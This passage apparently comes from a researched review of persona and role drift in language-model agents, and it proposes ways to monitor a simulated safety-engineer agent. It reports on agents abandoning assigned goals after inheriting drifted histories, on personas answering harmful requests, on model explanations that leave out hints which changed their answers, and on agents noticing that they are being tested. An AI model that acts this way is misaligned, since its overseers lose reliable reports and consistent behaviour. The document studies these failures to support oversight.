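Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential measurement of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts and let them talk for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced one copy's incoming message with a probe question and had a program score the answer. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. On average over 200 conversations, each copy gradually followed its own prompt less and the other copy's prompt more.

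Li and colleagues suspected the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, and found that it stayed roughly constant within each reply but dropped sharply between turns. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, the share would have fallen smoothly.

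Attention and compliance both fell in these measurements, but Li and colleagues write that the results show "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. The plotted attention also came from just one of the smaller model's many attention heads, in only 12 conversations.

The researchers then increased the system prompt's share of attention from *π* to *π*ᵏ, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompts better, but its accuracy on MMLU fell somewhat. This is good evidence that attention affects compliance, but it doesn't prove that falling attention caused the original drift, because raising attention enough could also offset some other cause. Repeating the system prompt also helped, and worked better than raising attention in the later turns.

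Another possible cause is that the history gives the agent examples to copy. A *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens in a setting where pursuing one goal ruled out another. It found evidence that agents became more likely to match patterns in their input as it grew longer. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents mostly kept to the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits, even under pressure to abandon it. But they often abandoned it when the researchers gave them a history in which weaker agents had already drifted. So the content of the history seems to matter as well as its length, and switching to a stronger model halfway through may not fix a review that has gone wrong.

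### Towards the default persona, or away from it

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tracked roles through dialogues of over 100 rounds. They used system prompts to assign eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, to seven models, and compared each model with and without a character. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as recipes or travel plans. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and put the text up to each point before separate test questions.

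The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and more so in the task dialogues. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the expected profile and towards the answers the model gave without a character. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished responses given with a character from those given without one. The characters were also more willing at first to answer harmful requests than the model without a character, but this difference shrank. Larger models lost less of the role, but none kept all of it. The dialogues were well within every model's input limit, so the models still had access to the system prompt.

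Similarly, in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models instructed to be sarcastic or cold moved towards their default behaviour over 100 turns, as the default-persona account would predict. The role of safety engineer is much closer to the default assistant than HAL 9000 is, so moving towards the default would change it less, but the change may also be harder to notice.

The default persona can change too. Without assigning an occupation, Ding and colleagues tested whether long coding sessions made models stop responding like trained assistants, which usually say they have no personal preferences. In one probe, they asked the model for its favourite programming language. The control was meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure as the real session.

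After one long session recorded with Claude, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 3, than after the filler. In this comparison, other companies' models had to continue a transcript that Claude had written, which may have affected their manner. When the researchers extended the test to 57 sessions, the change usually appeared early and did not build up steadily. Its size is uncertain because judges from different model families disagreed even about the direction of the average change. In a later addition, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changed.

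Lu and colleagues measured models' internal activity and found only slight drift in coding and writing conversations, but much more in conversations about therapy or philosophy. A model may say it likes Python while remaining an assistant in most other respects. Neither result shows how long a safety engineer role lasts, but both are reasons to run the neutral control through the same task instead of relying on its answers in a fresh conversation.

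### Taking on the other agent's role

An agent talking to another agent can drift towards its partner's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent arranging a hotel booking, a car sale or a supply contract. In one hotel conversation, the customer agent started talking like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the real hotel agent accepted.

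Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of sale. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and most conversations ended before turn 10. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that did not, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Echoing was much rarer in conversations between a doctor and a patient.

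About 93% of all runs ended with a completed transaction. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in these runs, so a completed transaction was no sign that the agents had kept their roles. They used GPT-4o to detect echoing, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 91% of the time, but the labels were based on the agents' language as well as their decisions.

Echoing, in which an agent takes over another agent's job, is different from the convergence of opinions that Yao found in discussions. The safety engineer may still be doing its job if it accepts the budget officer's argument that a delay would bankrupt the company, but it is echoing if it starts looking for ways to protect the budget.

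### When the role drops out of the system prompt

A role can also disappear because the software stops sending it. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and began referring to Paul as someone else after a series of automated check-ins. The software had included the persona in the system prompt when starting a session but omitted it when resuming one. The conversation history remained, so the model could still read what Paul had written.

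Fraile Navarro recreated the fault with between 1 and 15 automated check-ins before a message from a person. The agent never failed in 20 sessions with the persona, Paul, in every system prompt. It failed in 37 of 40 with the persona only in the first, for example by treating the message as meant for somebody else. A single check-in was enough to cause a failure. Restoring the persona in time for the person's message prevented the failure in all 20 sessions he tried. In five other sessions, he restored it after the agent had treated Paul as someone else, and the agent answered as Paul again every time.

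The conversation history could sometimes keep the agent in its role. In 20 sessions where the system prompt went missing after a conversation rich in details about Paul, with no check-in, the agent never treated Paul as someone else.

The loss was also easy to overlook, because some agents resumed normal conversation after the user corrected them. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of these 18 agents answered mainly as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the persona in their system prompt.

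The missing text also included the check-in instructions and information about the chat channel, so its absence could explain some of the failures without any change of identity. The experiments used one model and one software setup, and an agent's name doesn't show how it would make decisions. The company should still inspect what its software sends to the model on every turn, because the transcript alone may not show that the role is missing.

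### Restating the role

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to keep a role in place. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms talking to a friend about school. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

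One method repeated the whole role description after the words "As a reminder of your persona". Another used a short reminder that began "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt". The researchers sent each reminder on a fixed schedule or when the ratings had changed enough. In the last method, a monitoring model compared the current ratings with the initial ratings and wrote an instruction to correct specific behaviours. Every message stayed in the student's input for only one reply.

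| Method | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after a change in ratings | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role, after a change in ratings | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction of specific behaviours | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

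Repeating the full role worked somewhat better than the short reminder. Sending the message only after the ratings changed had no clear advantage over sending it on a fixed schedule, perhaps because the role had already drifted by then.

The 87% covers only the period after the second rating. Much of the decline happened earlier, between the student's second and fourth replies, before the researchers had intervened. Over the whole conversation, the corrected student lost 7.7 points, compared with 19.9 without intervention. A company that restates a role should therefore start within the first few replies. It should also repeat the reminder often, because ratings usually fell again when a reply came without one.

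The correction method had another advantage in this experiment because the monitoring model worked from the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success. It may have taught the student to score well without improving the portrayal overall. The equivalent in the launch review would be a message such as "You are giving too little importance to the overheated units". That might restore the engineer's earlier verdicts, but they would not be evidence that the role still works, because the message is an instruction about how to decide.

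Ding and colleagues found that a reminder's content may matter less than expected. A single exchange of about 78 tokens, including the reminder "You are an AI assistant", brought most models back to the usual assistant manner. But in a separate test of strict output formats, the exchange helped no more than a similar one that did not mention identity. Some of the benefit may come from interrupting the long task, so the company should compare its role reminder with a neutral interruption of the same length.

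Explicit wording reduced echoing only a little. Shekkizhar and colleagues told some customer agents that they were not responsible for the hotel's success, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in at least 64% of conversations under every wording. Requiring each agent to state its role in a separate field of every reply reduced echoing to 9%. The researchers excluded the Gemini models, including the worst performer, from that test, so the 9% isn't comparable with the 70% at the top of the original range. They also tried refreshing the agents' roles periodically, but this disrupted the flow of the conversation.

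### Context compaction

When a conversation approaches the model's input limit, many systems replace most of it with a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) calls this context compaction and tests whether side constraints survive it. In one design, *RECAP* (2026), the software keeps the original task prompt and the latest step, and the model writes a handoff summary of the rest. A role in the system prompt survives compaction as long as the software sends that prompt again, but a role the user assigned during the conversation survives only if the summary includes it.

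Such a role may be especially easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than specifications of what to build. "Worry more about a missed hazard than about a late launch" is an instruction about how to work. Task scores barely changed when the researchers forced compaction on models with very large input limits, so a company that tracks only completed tasks might not notice the loss.

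Compaction doesn't reliably reverse drift either. Across the 169 compactions that Ding and colleagues examined, the loss of the default assistant manner changed by an average of only 0.03 points. A summary could even preserve drift from an assigned role. If the safety engineer agent no longer treats a swollen casing as important when it writes the summary, it may leave the casing out.

### Sounding like an engineer without deciding like one

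After an agent in an engineer's role has written forty reviews about hazards and failure modes, its next review can still sound like an engineer's work even if the role description no longer affects the verdict. The agent can easily reuse the vocabulary of its earlier reviews, but its verdict also depends on the cost estimates, the other agents' arguments and its own earlier recommendations.

The tumour-board specialists showed that, even in a single answer, an agent can use the language of its role without making the decisions that role would make. Over a long task, the conversation history also helps sustain that language.

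Conversely, an agent in an engineer role may stop using technical terms but still halt any launch that the control would let through. Luz de Araujo et al. and Leins et al. measured mainly how well models expressed their roles, so their results can't show how quickly a professional role loses its effect on a decision.

### Monitoring the safety engineer

A reasonable routine combines a quick check on every turn with occasional tests of the agent's decisions. The intervals below are a starting point, based on how early drift appeared in these experiments.

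| When | What to check | What should stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Every call to the model | A program compares the role text in the outgoing system prompt with the original | The text is missing or different |
| At the start, after the 4th and 8th replies, then every 20 replies | Copies of the engineer and the control decide on the same probe files | The role has lost more than half of its starting effect, and a second batch confirms it |
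| After every compaction, restart or change of model, and just before the final verdict | The same probe files | The same result |
| After every exchange with another agent | A reader checks whose goals the engineer is arguing for | The engineer is pursuing the other agent's goal |

The probe files should be short and describe invented launches on which the engineer and the control initially made different decisions. Four launches would work well, with or without a severe fault and with or without serious consequences for delay, because the engineer's decisions can show whether it still gives faults extra weight or has begun to delay everything. Each probe should include an instruction to set the current review aside, so that the agent doesn't mix up the two launches.

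Suppose the engineer initially delays one of these launches 73% of the time and the control does so 50% of the time, a difference of 1 in log-odds. With 100 answers from each agent at a later check, an intact role would appear to have lost more than half its effect about one time in twenty by chance, so the routine needs a second batch. A role that had lost all its effect would go undetected in the first batch about as rarely. The limit of one half is a judgement call, and a company with more at stake could set a stricter limit and collect more answers.

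Generating two hundred answers per check may be too expensive during live work. The company can instead rehearse the task on a past launch, find out when the role's effect starts to fade, and divide the real task into runs that end before that point. The program that checks the system prompt should still run on every call.

If a check fails, adding a reminder and continuing is risky because the history still contains what the agent wrote after the role weakened. It is safer to start a new agent with the full role and give it the original test records rather than the old agent's summary. The company should then redo any verdict the old agent reached after the last check it passed.

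## Telling a different viewpoint from role text

Suppose the monitoring works, and the safety engineer agent still recommends delays that the neutral control would not. This difference alone doesn't justify the company in reporting that it obtained an engineer's perspective on the launch, in any of the several senses of "perspective". A lower threshold for recommending delays would be enough to produce the same difference.

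### What a perspective could be

A human safety engineer at a launch meeting may know something her colleagues don't, such as how a similar casing failed last year. She may consistently give faults more weight than they do, or make different mistakes from theirs. If the factory's workers chose her as their representative, she also has the standing to speak for them.

| Meaning of "perspective" | Test | What a role prompt contributes |
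|---|---|---|
| Information that others lack | Compare the documents, measurements and events available to each agent | No new observations, though it may send an agent with tools to different documents |
| Stable weights of its own | Vary one fact at a time, then repeat with new wording and later in the task | Possibly different weights, which the company has to demonstrate |
| Errors that others don't make | Compare the agents' mistakes on past cases with known outcomes | Possibly different errors, which the company has to demonstrate |
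| Standing to speak for a group | Ask whether the group chose the representative and can correct or dismiss it | None |

Copies of one model share the same training, and a system prompt adds only what the developer wrote. An agent given the role "safety engineer" can't learn from those words that a battery's casing failed last year. The role can make the agent more likely to mention something every copy has learned, such as why lithium cells swell, but that general knowledge is not evidence about the battery in question.

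An agent with tools can find information that other agents lack, and its role may influence where it looks. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) describes a research assistant whose six personas search an archive of about 6,900 documents. Each persona rewords the user's question, retrieves documents and interprets them. An early design used named characters, but the researchers realised that a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner would probably word a query almost identically, so they switched to personas with explicit search rules, including what to set aside. The "network mapper", for example, looks for collaborations and gives low priority to work by a single author.

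Brennan and Cheong propose comparing the documents that the personas retrieve for the same question. They give no overlap figures, so it is unclear whether the personas found different evidence. The comparison also needs two searches by the same persona as a baseline. Even a large difference might come entirely from the search rules, which they keep separate from the character description and which a developer could use without it.

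A test of weights should rule out agents that simply give the most popular answer. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, write pairs of identities for which the same question has opposite correct answers, and count a success only when both agents answer correctly. The company could similarly write a file that should lead the engineer to recommend a delay and the budget officer to recommend a launch. If both agents pass, the factorial test can show whether their weights differ or only their thresholds. The tumour-board specialists would fail the test for separate errors, because they mostly made the same mistakes.

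No experiment on the agent can establish that it has standing to speak for customers. A customer representative has that standing because customers chose her and can object when she misrepresents them, even if she is bad at predicting what they want. Predicting their answers perfectly would not give an agent the same standing.

### What an agent says about itself

The easiest way to check whether a role has worked is to ask the agent about itself, and the answers often look convincing. *The Personality Illusion* gave 12 models an agreeable persona and a personality questionnaire. It also measured sycophancy by asking each model about a moral dilemma, repeating the question with a user's opposing opinion, and recording whether the model switched sides. In people, agreeableness predicts this kind of conformity, so the persona should have affected both measures.

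The researchers then tried to infer from each measure whether a model had the persona. In the main comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in the questionnaire's agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50, while the same rise in switching multiplied them by 1.03. Even with the most favourable of three prompting styles, the rise in switching multiplied the odds by only about 1.4. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the questionnaire scores but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game. However, the analysis combined the 12 models, so opposite changes in different models could have cancelled out. None of the models was a reasoning model.

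The 30 character descriptions that Kocielnik and colleagues tested did not make models' behaviour match their self-descriptions either. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had given self-descriptions that predicted their behaviour in a separate conversation, and the characters weakened that link. Without personas, when a model expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias, it tended to make more stereotyped associations, with an average correlation of −0.59.

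A missing correlation shows only that questionnaire answers didn't predict behaviour, which may still have changed. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, provide better evidence on how much behaviour changes. They wrote 11 short decision tasks and checked that people's choices in each one correlated with the relevant questionnaire answers. Then they gave 14 models personas that were high or low in each of five broad traits. On a scale from 1 to 5, the target was 4 for a high persona and 2 for a low one.

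In 12 of the 14 models, the decisions missed the target by more than the questionnaire answers did. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average miss was 0.54 points for decisions and 0.31 for the questionnaire. It would be easy to conclude that the personas barely affected its decisions, but the numbers imply otherwise. If $D_H$ and $D_L$ are the decision scores under the high and low personas, then

$$|4-D_H| + |D_L-2| \;\ge\; 2-(D_H-D_L)$$

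The average miss is half the left-hand side, so a miss of 0.54 means that decisions under the two personas differed by at least 0.93 points on average, when the intended difference was 2. A model that made the same decisions under both personas would have missed by at least 1 point on average, and all 14 models missed by less.

Some of this change may be role text, though. Each model chose a number, such as how many points to allocate, and then explained its choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scored the number and the explanation together, so a persona that changed only the explanation could have changed the score.

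Okada and colleagues avoided this problem in their foraging experiment by analysing only the agents' choices. These still varied with the role, so assigned personalities can change behaviour as well as self-descriptions. The study's broad personality statements also unintentionally changed how the agents learned about the danger.

An agent may know a plain fact about its role but mention it only when asked directly. Zhao and Zhao gave three GPT-5.6 models 16 invented identities, each with a name, a mission and a "parent" identity that came before it. When asked directly for the parent, the models named it in all 48 combinations of model and identity. When asked for a four-sentence self-description that included where the agent came from, they named it in only one.

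Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. Brennan and Cheong report that their characters often did, most vocally a sceptical character who asked whether the evaluator was cataloguing its ethics. If some roles make an agent more suspicious of tests, that suspicion could partly explain a difference between two roles on a questionnaire.

### Stated reasons

The engineer's role makes the agent more likely to give safety reasons, whatever caused its verdict. If it writes that it recommends a delay because two units overheated, the overheating may not have caused the recommendation. The company will naturally assume it did, because an explanation concerns the actual decision and so may seem more trustworthy than a questionnaire.

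Experiments that plant a known influence in the prompt show that models' explanations can omit what affected their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose A on new questions but almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in the prompt. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

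These models are old, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. The experiments also used hints that a model might have reason not to mention, whereas a fault in a launch file is an acceptable reason to delay. In the launch review, the more likely problem is that the model's explanation cites the fault when the fault made no difference. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this, since GPT-5.4 could identify the more reliable source but rarely acted on that knowledge.

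Reasoning that comes before a decision can influence it. Yang and colleagues had models identify their personality, say which traits the situation involved, and plan a consistent action before deciding. The gap between self-description and decision narrowed by 21% on average, and it narrowed in 12 of 13 models. In a comparison of seven models, ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not narrow the gap on average. The improvement seems to depend on telling the model to act consistently, so it is better evidence that the model can follow that instruction than that its usual explanations are accurate.

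The company can check a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to, as in the factorial test. If the engineer recommends a delay just as often when the file is edited to show normal results for the two overheated units, the overheating didn't cause the verdict on that file. The company should also change facts that the engineer didn't cite, such as the cost of a delay, because the explanation may have left out a cause.

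### Roles inside the model

A developer who runs an open-weight model can also look for the role in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using six occupational roles that included a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor and a cashier. In each role, the models answered the same 90 questions, 15 from that role's field and 75 from the other roles' fields.

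For each question, the researchers subtracted the activations that the model produced with its default prompt:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{role}} - h_{\text{default}}$$

This removes much of what the question contributes. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it expressed the role. The researchers kept answers that scored at least 2, gave more weight to those that scored 3, and averaged the results so that questions inside and outside the role's field counted equally. This average is the *role vector*, which points in the direction that the role moves the model's activations.

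The vectors were very stable. The researchers built each one 30 times and compared them with a cosine score, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. When they let the model's answers vary, the average score between vectors for the same role was 0.90 to 0.98 on Qwen and 0.91 to 0.97 on Llama. Every vector was closest to the average for its own role. The mergers lawyer and the law professor share a field, but their vectors were about 50 degrees apart on Qwen and 37 on Llama.

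The roles were also recognisable from questions outside their own fields. On Qwen, vectors built from questions inside and outside a role's field had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 when they came from the same role and 0.37 when they came from different roles. On Llama, the averages were 0.77 and 0.55. The main exception was the cashier on Llama, whose vectors from questions in other fields often resembled another role's.

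The researchers then removed the role prompt and added the vector to the activations as the model wrote its answer. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and the judge gave it full marks for expressing the role. On Qwen, the success rate rose by 22.8 percentage points, from about 9% to 32%. A random vector of the same size had no clear effect. On Llama, the rate rose by 7.0 points, and only when the model always picked the most probable next token. So a model can represent a role clearly even when adding that representation barely changes its answers.

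An ordinary role prompt worked at least as well as the vector. On Qwen, the two had similar success rates overall, but on questions in the role's own field the prompt succeeded 80.0% of the time and the vector 55.6%. On Llama, the prompt was about 20 points ahead overall. About a quarter of the prompted answers simply named the role, which accounts for some of the prompt's apparent lead on Llama. Adding a weak version of the vector raised the prompt's success rate by 5.0 to 7.8 points.

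The vectors did not make the role last longer either. In 30-turn conversations on Qwen, role expression faded at about the same rate with the vector as with the prompt. Combining the two gave the strongest expression at the start, but it faded faster and ended near the prompt's level. On Llama, the vector alone was weaker than the prompt throughout, and the combination faded at the same rate as the prompt. Each condition had only 18 conversations, too few to rule out a modest difference.

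These role vectors could largely represent a way of writing, so a stable, distinct engineer vector doesn't prove that the model has an engineer's viewpoint. The researchers built the vectors from answers that already expressed the role well, then tested them by measuring role expression again. They did not measure whether the lawyer and the professor would make different decisions or weigh a fact differently. A company could add an engineer vector to a model reviewing launch files and run the factorial test, but a role prompt is simpler, so the vector would be worth using only if it clearly did better.

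Activations may be useful for detecting a role that rarely shows in the text. Outside a role's field, at most 35% of answers fully expressed the role under any condition, yet the activations usually still identified it. Part of a launch file lies outside an engineer's field, so activations could also identify the engineer role there when the text rarely shows it.

Scores for role expression also depend on the judge. When Zhao and Zhao had two models grade the same answers about identity, Claude Opus 5 gave an average score 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra did. A company that changes its judge halfway through a project could mistake this kind of difference for drift.

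### Simulated people

Another problem with the title "customer advocate" is that it refers to real people. A company might even create a hundred simulated customers, each with an age, a job and a life story, to find out what customers think of the battery.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in large US surveys and compared its answers with those of the corresponding groups. They argued that the model had learned the opinion patterns of different groups, and that a suitable description could make it produce the one that matched. If so, researchers could use the model to test a questionnaire in an afternoon, or to study questions that might distress human participants.

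In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models often gave answers closer to what outsiders imagine about a group than to what its members say, and their answers varied less than the members' did. The researchers trace this partly to training. People rarely state their identity in text they post online, so much of what a model learns about a group may come from outsiders' descriptions. Training also rewards likely answers, which can erase minority views within a group.

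*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* found that models told they were native speakers of a language chose more confrontational responses to interpersonal problems than the same models did when writing in that language. This is another reason to doubt such roles. Telling a model it is a native speaker can produce a different viewpoint from having it write in the language, though the comparison doesn't show what real speakers would advise.

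In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated people on experiments instead of surveys. They rebuilt 12 classic studies of judgement, strategic games and social behaviour, and ran them with ten models. The simulated participants had no role, a general role as a human participant, demographic details matching the original sample, or those details plus a life story. They analysed the results with the original studies' statistical tests.

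Their first score measures whether people and agents support the same conclusion. If $\pi_h$ and $\pi_a$ are the probabilities that the human and simulated data assign to a real effect, the basic version of the score is

$$\pi_h\pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a)$$

The human evidence was very strong, so $\pi_h$ was close to 1 and the score was close to $\pi_a$. The best score was 0.53, from Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details, and the average for single models was about 0.40. Demographic details helped nine of the ten models compared with no role, but the improvement was barely statistically significant. Life stories helped some models and hurt others, with no clear gain overall.

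A second score compares the sizes of the effects. The best agent scored 0.265, while a perfect replication with people would score about 0.93, allowing for chance. The agents mainly failed to reproduce which effects were larger than others, with a correlation of at most 0.31. That would be a serious weakness for a company using simulated customers to choose the most effective of several warning labels. The simulated effects tended to be more extreme than the human ones. A lack of variety among the simulated participants could contribute, because researchers usually measure an effect relative to how much participants differ.

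Supporters of simulation can reply that these experiments date from 1946 to 2007 and used mostly Western participants, so the scores may not apply to a customer survey today. Liu and colleagues also treat the agent's design as something researchers can improve, and found that changing the description often mattered more than using a larger model. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that simulation can be worthwhile when it supplements human participants or spares them harm, but their remedies reduced the problems without removing them.

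These replies support using simulated customers to find confusing questions before a survey goes out, but not using them to replace the survey, at least until the company has compared simulated and real answers on similar questions. Even if the agents' predictions improved, they wouldn't have standing to speak for customers, because customers would still have no way to object to what the agents said on their behalf.

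### Three titles on one approval

Treating roles as independent people can make a launch look much safer than it is. In an invented example, one battery in ten is unsafe, and a reviewer approves 20% of unsafe batteries and 90% of safe ones. If three independent reviewers all approve a battery, the probability that it is unsafe is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.2^3}{0.1\times0.2^3+0.9\times0.9^3}\approx 0.1\%$$

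If the three reviewers are copies that always agree, their approvals count as one, and the probability is about 2.4%, roughly 20 times higher than if they judged independently. Real copies will usually fall between these extremes, and the effective group size would show where. The danger is greater when the same model also wrote the launch plan, because it may well overlook a hazard it missed while writing when it reviews the plan as safety engineer, budget officer and customer advocate.

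Disagreement can also mislead, because a sceptic instructed in its system prompt to challenge every plan will object to good plans as well as bad ones. In the surgical department that Bai and colleagues simulated, the deputy raised far fewer objections when it was instructed to soften disagreement. A manager who reads a transcript full of objections and replies may believe the plan has survived serious scrutiny, when the number of objections mostly reflects the prompt.

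The company can test this by giving the sceptic pairs of files that are identical except that one has a planted fault. If the sceptic objects equally often and equally strongly to both, the company can't use its objections to tell whether a file has the fault. The company should also check whether the sceptic ever identifies the fault, since an agent can object to a battery's price and miss a fire risk.

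Names and voices can make agents seem more like separate people. Brennan and Cheong describe an event platform where someone suggested offering a female voice as an alternative to an agent's male one. Both versions would have behaved identically, but users might still have seen different personalities, since research on voice assistants has found that a voice alone can trigger gender stereotypes about competence. A launch panel with three names and portraits could mislead a manager in the same way.

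The people affected by a decision may lose most. Suppose the company records the customer advocate's approval as consultation with customers. The agent has read the letters in the launch file, but it hasn't heard from anyone who didn't write. A real customer might mention that she charges the battery under her pillow at night. Nobody at the company will learn this from a role description, however sympathetic, and the customer will have had no chance to object to the launch.

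Stereotypes can enter such a panel without anyone choosing them. When Brennan and Cheong moved their archive assistant to a new development environment, three of the six personas disappeared and three new ones appeared, apparently written by an AI assistant in that environment. Several paired an ethnic name with a stereotyped role, such as an East Asian name for a technology critic. A company could end up with a panel that looks diverse although no one from the groups it appears to represent had any say in it.

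### Considerations worth checking

A role can still be useful. A reviewer with no special knowledge or standing can point out something important, and the company can check it without deciding whether the agent has a perspective.

In a small example, Brennan and Cheong asked a sceptical character and an earnest one, running on the same model, how to handle a colleague who repeatedly takes credit for the user's work. Both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested almost the same words for it. Only the sceptical character advised the user to distinguish carelessness from malice, document the evidence and then go to a manager if necessary. When the researchers asked about feedback on a friend's weak novel, the two characters gave five of the same pieces of advice, and each added at least one of its own.

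Factual questions produced a similar pattern. All the characters answered correctly, but when asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a physics student character added that the result differs in floating-point arithmetic, the approximate method computers use for decimals. Someone writing software would find that warning useful.

Each character answered each question only once, in one long conversation, so some of these additions may have been due to chance. The advice to document evidence is sensible either way. If the safety engineer points out that the launch file contains no test of charging under bedding, the company can confirm the omission by reading the file and then run the test, without having to give any weight to the title "safety engineer".
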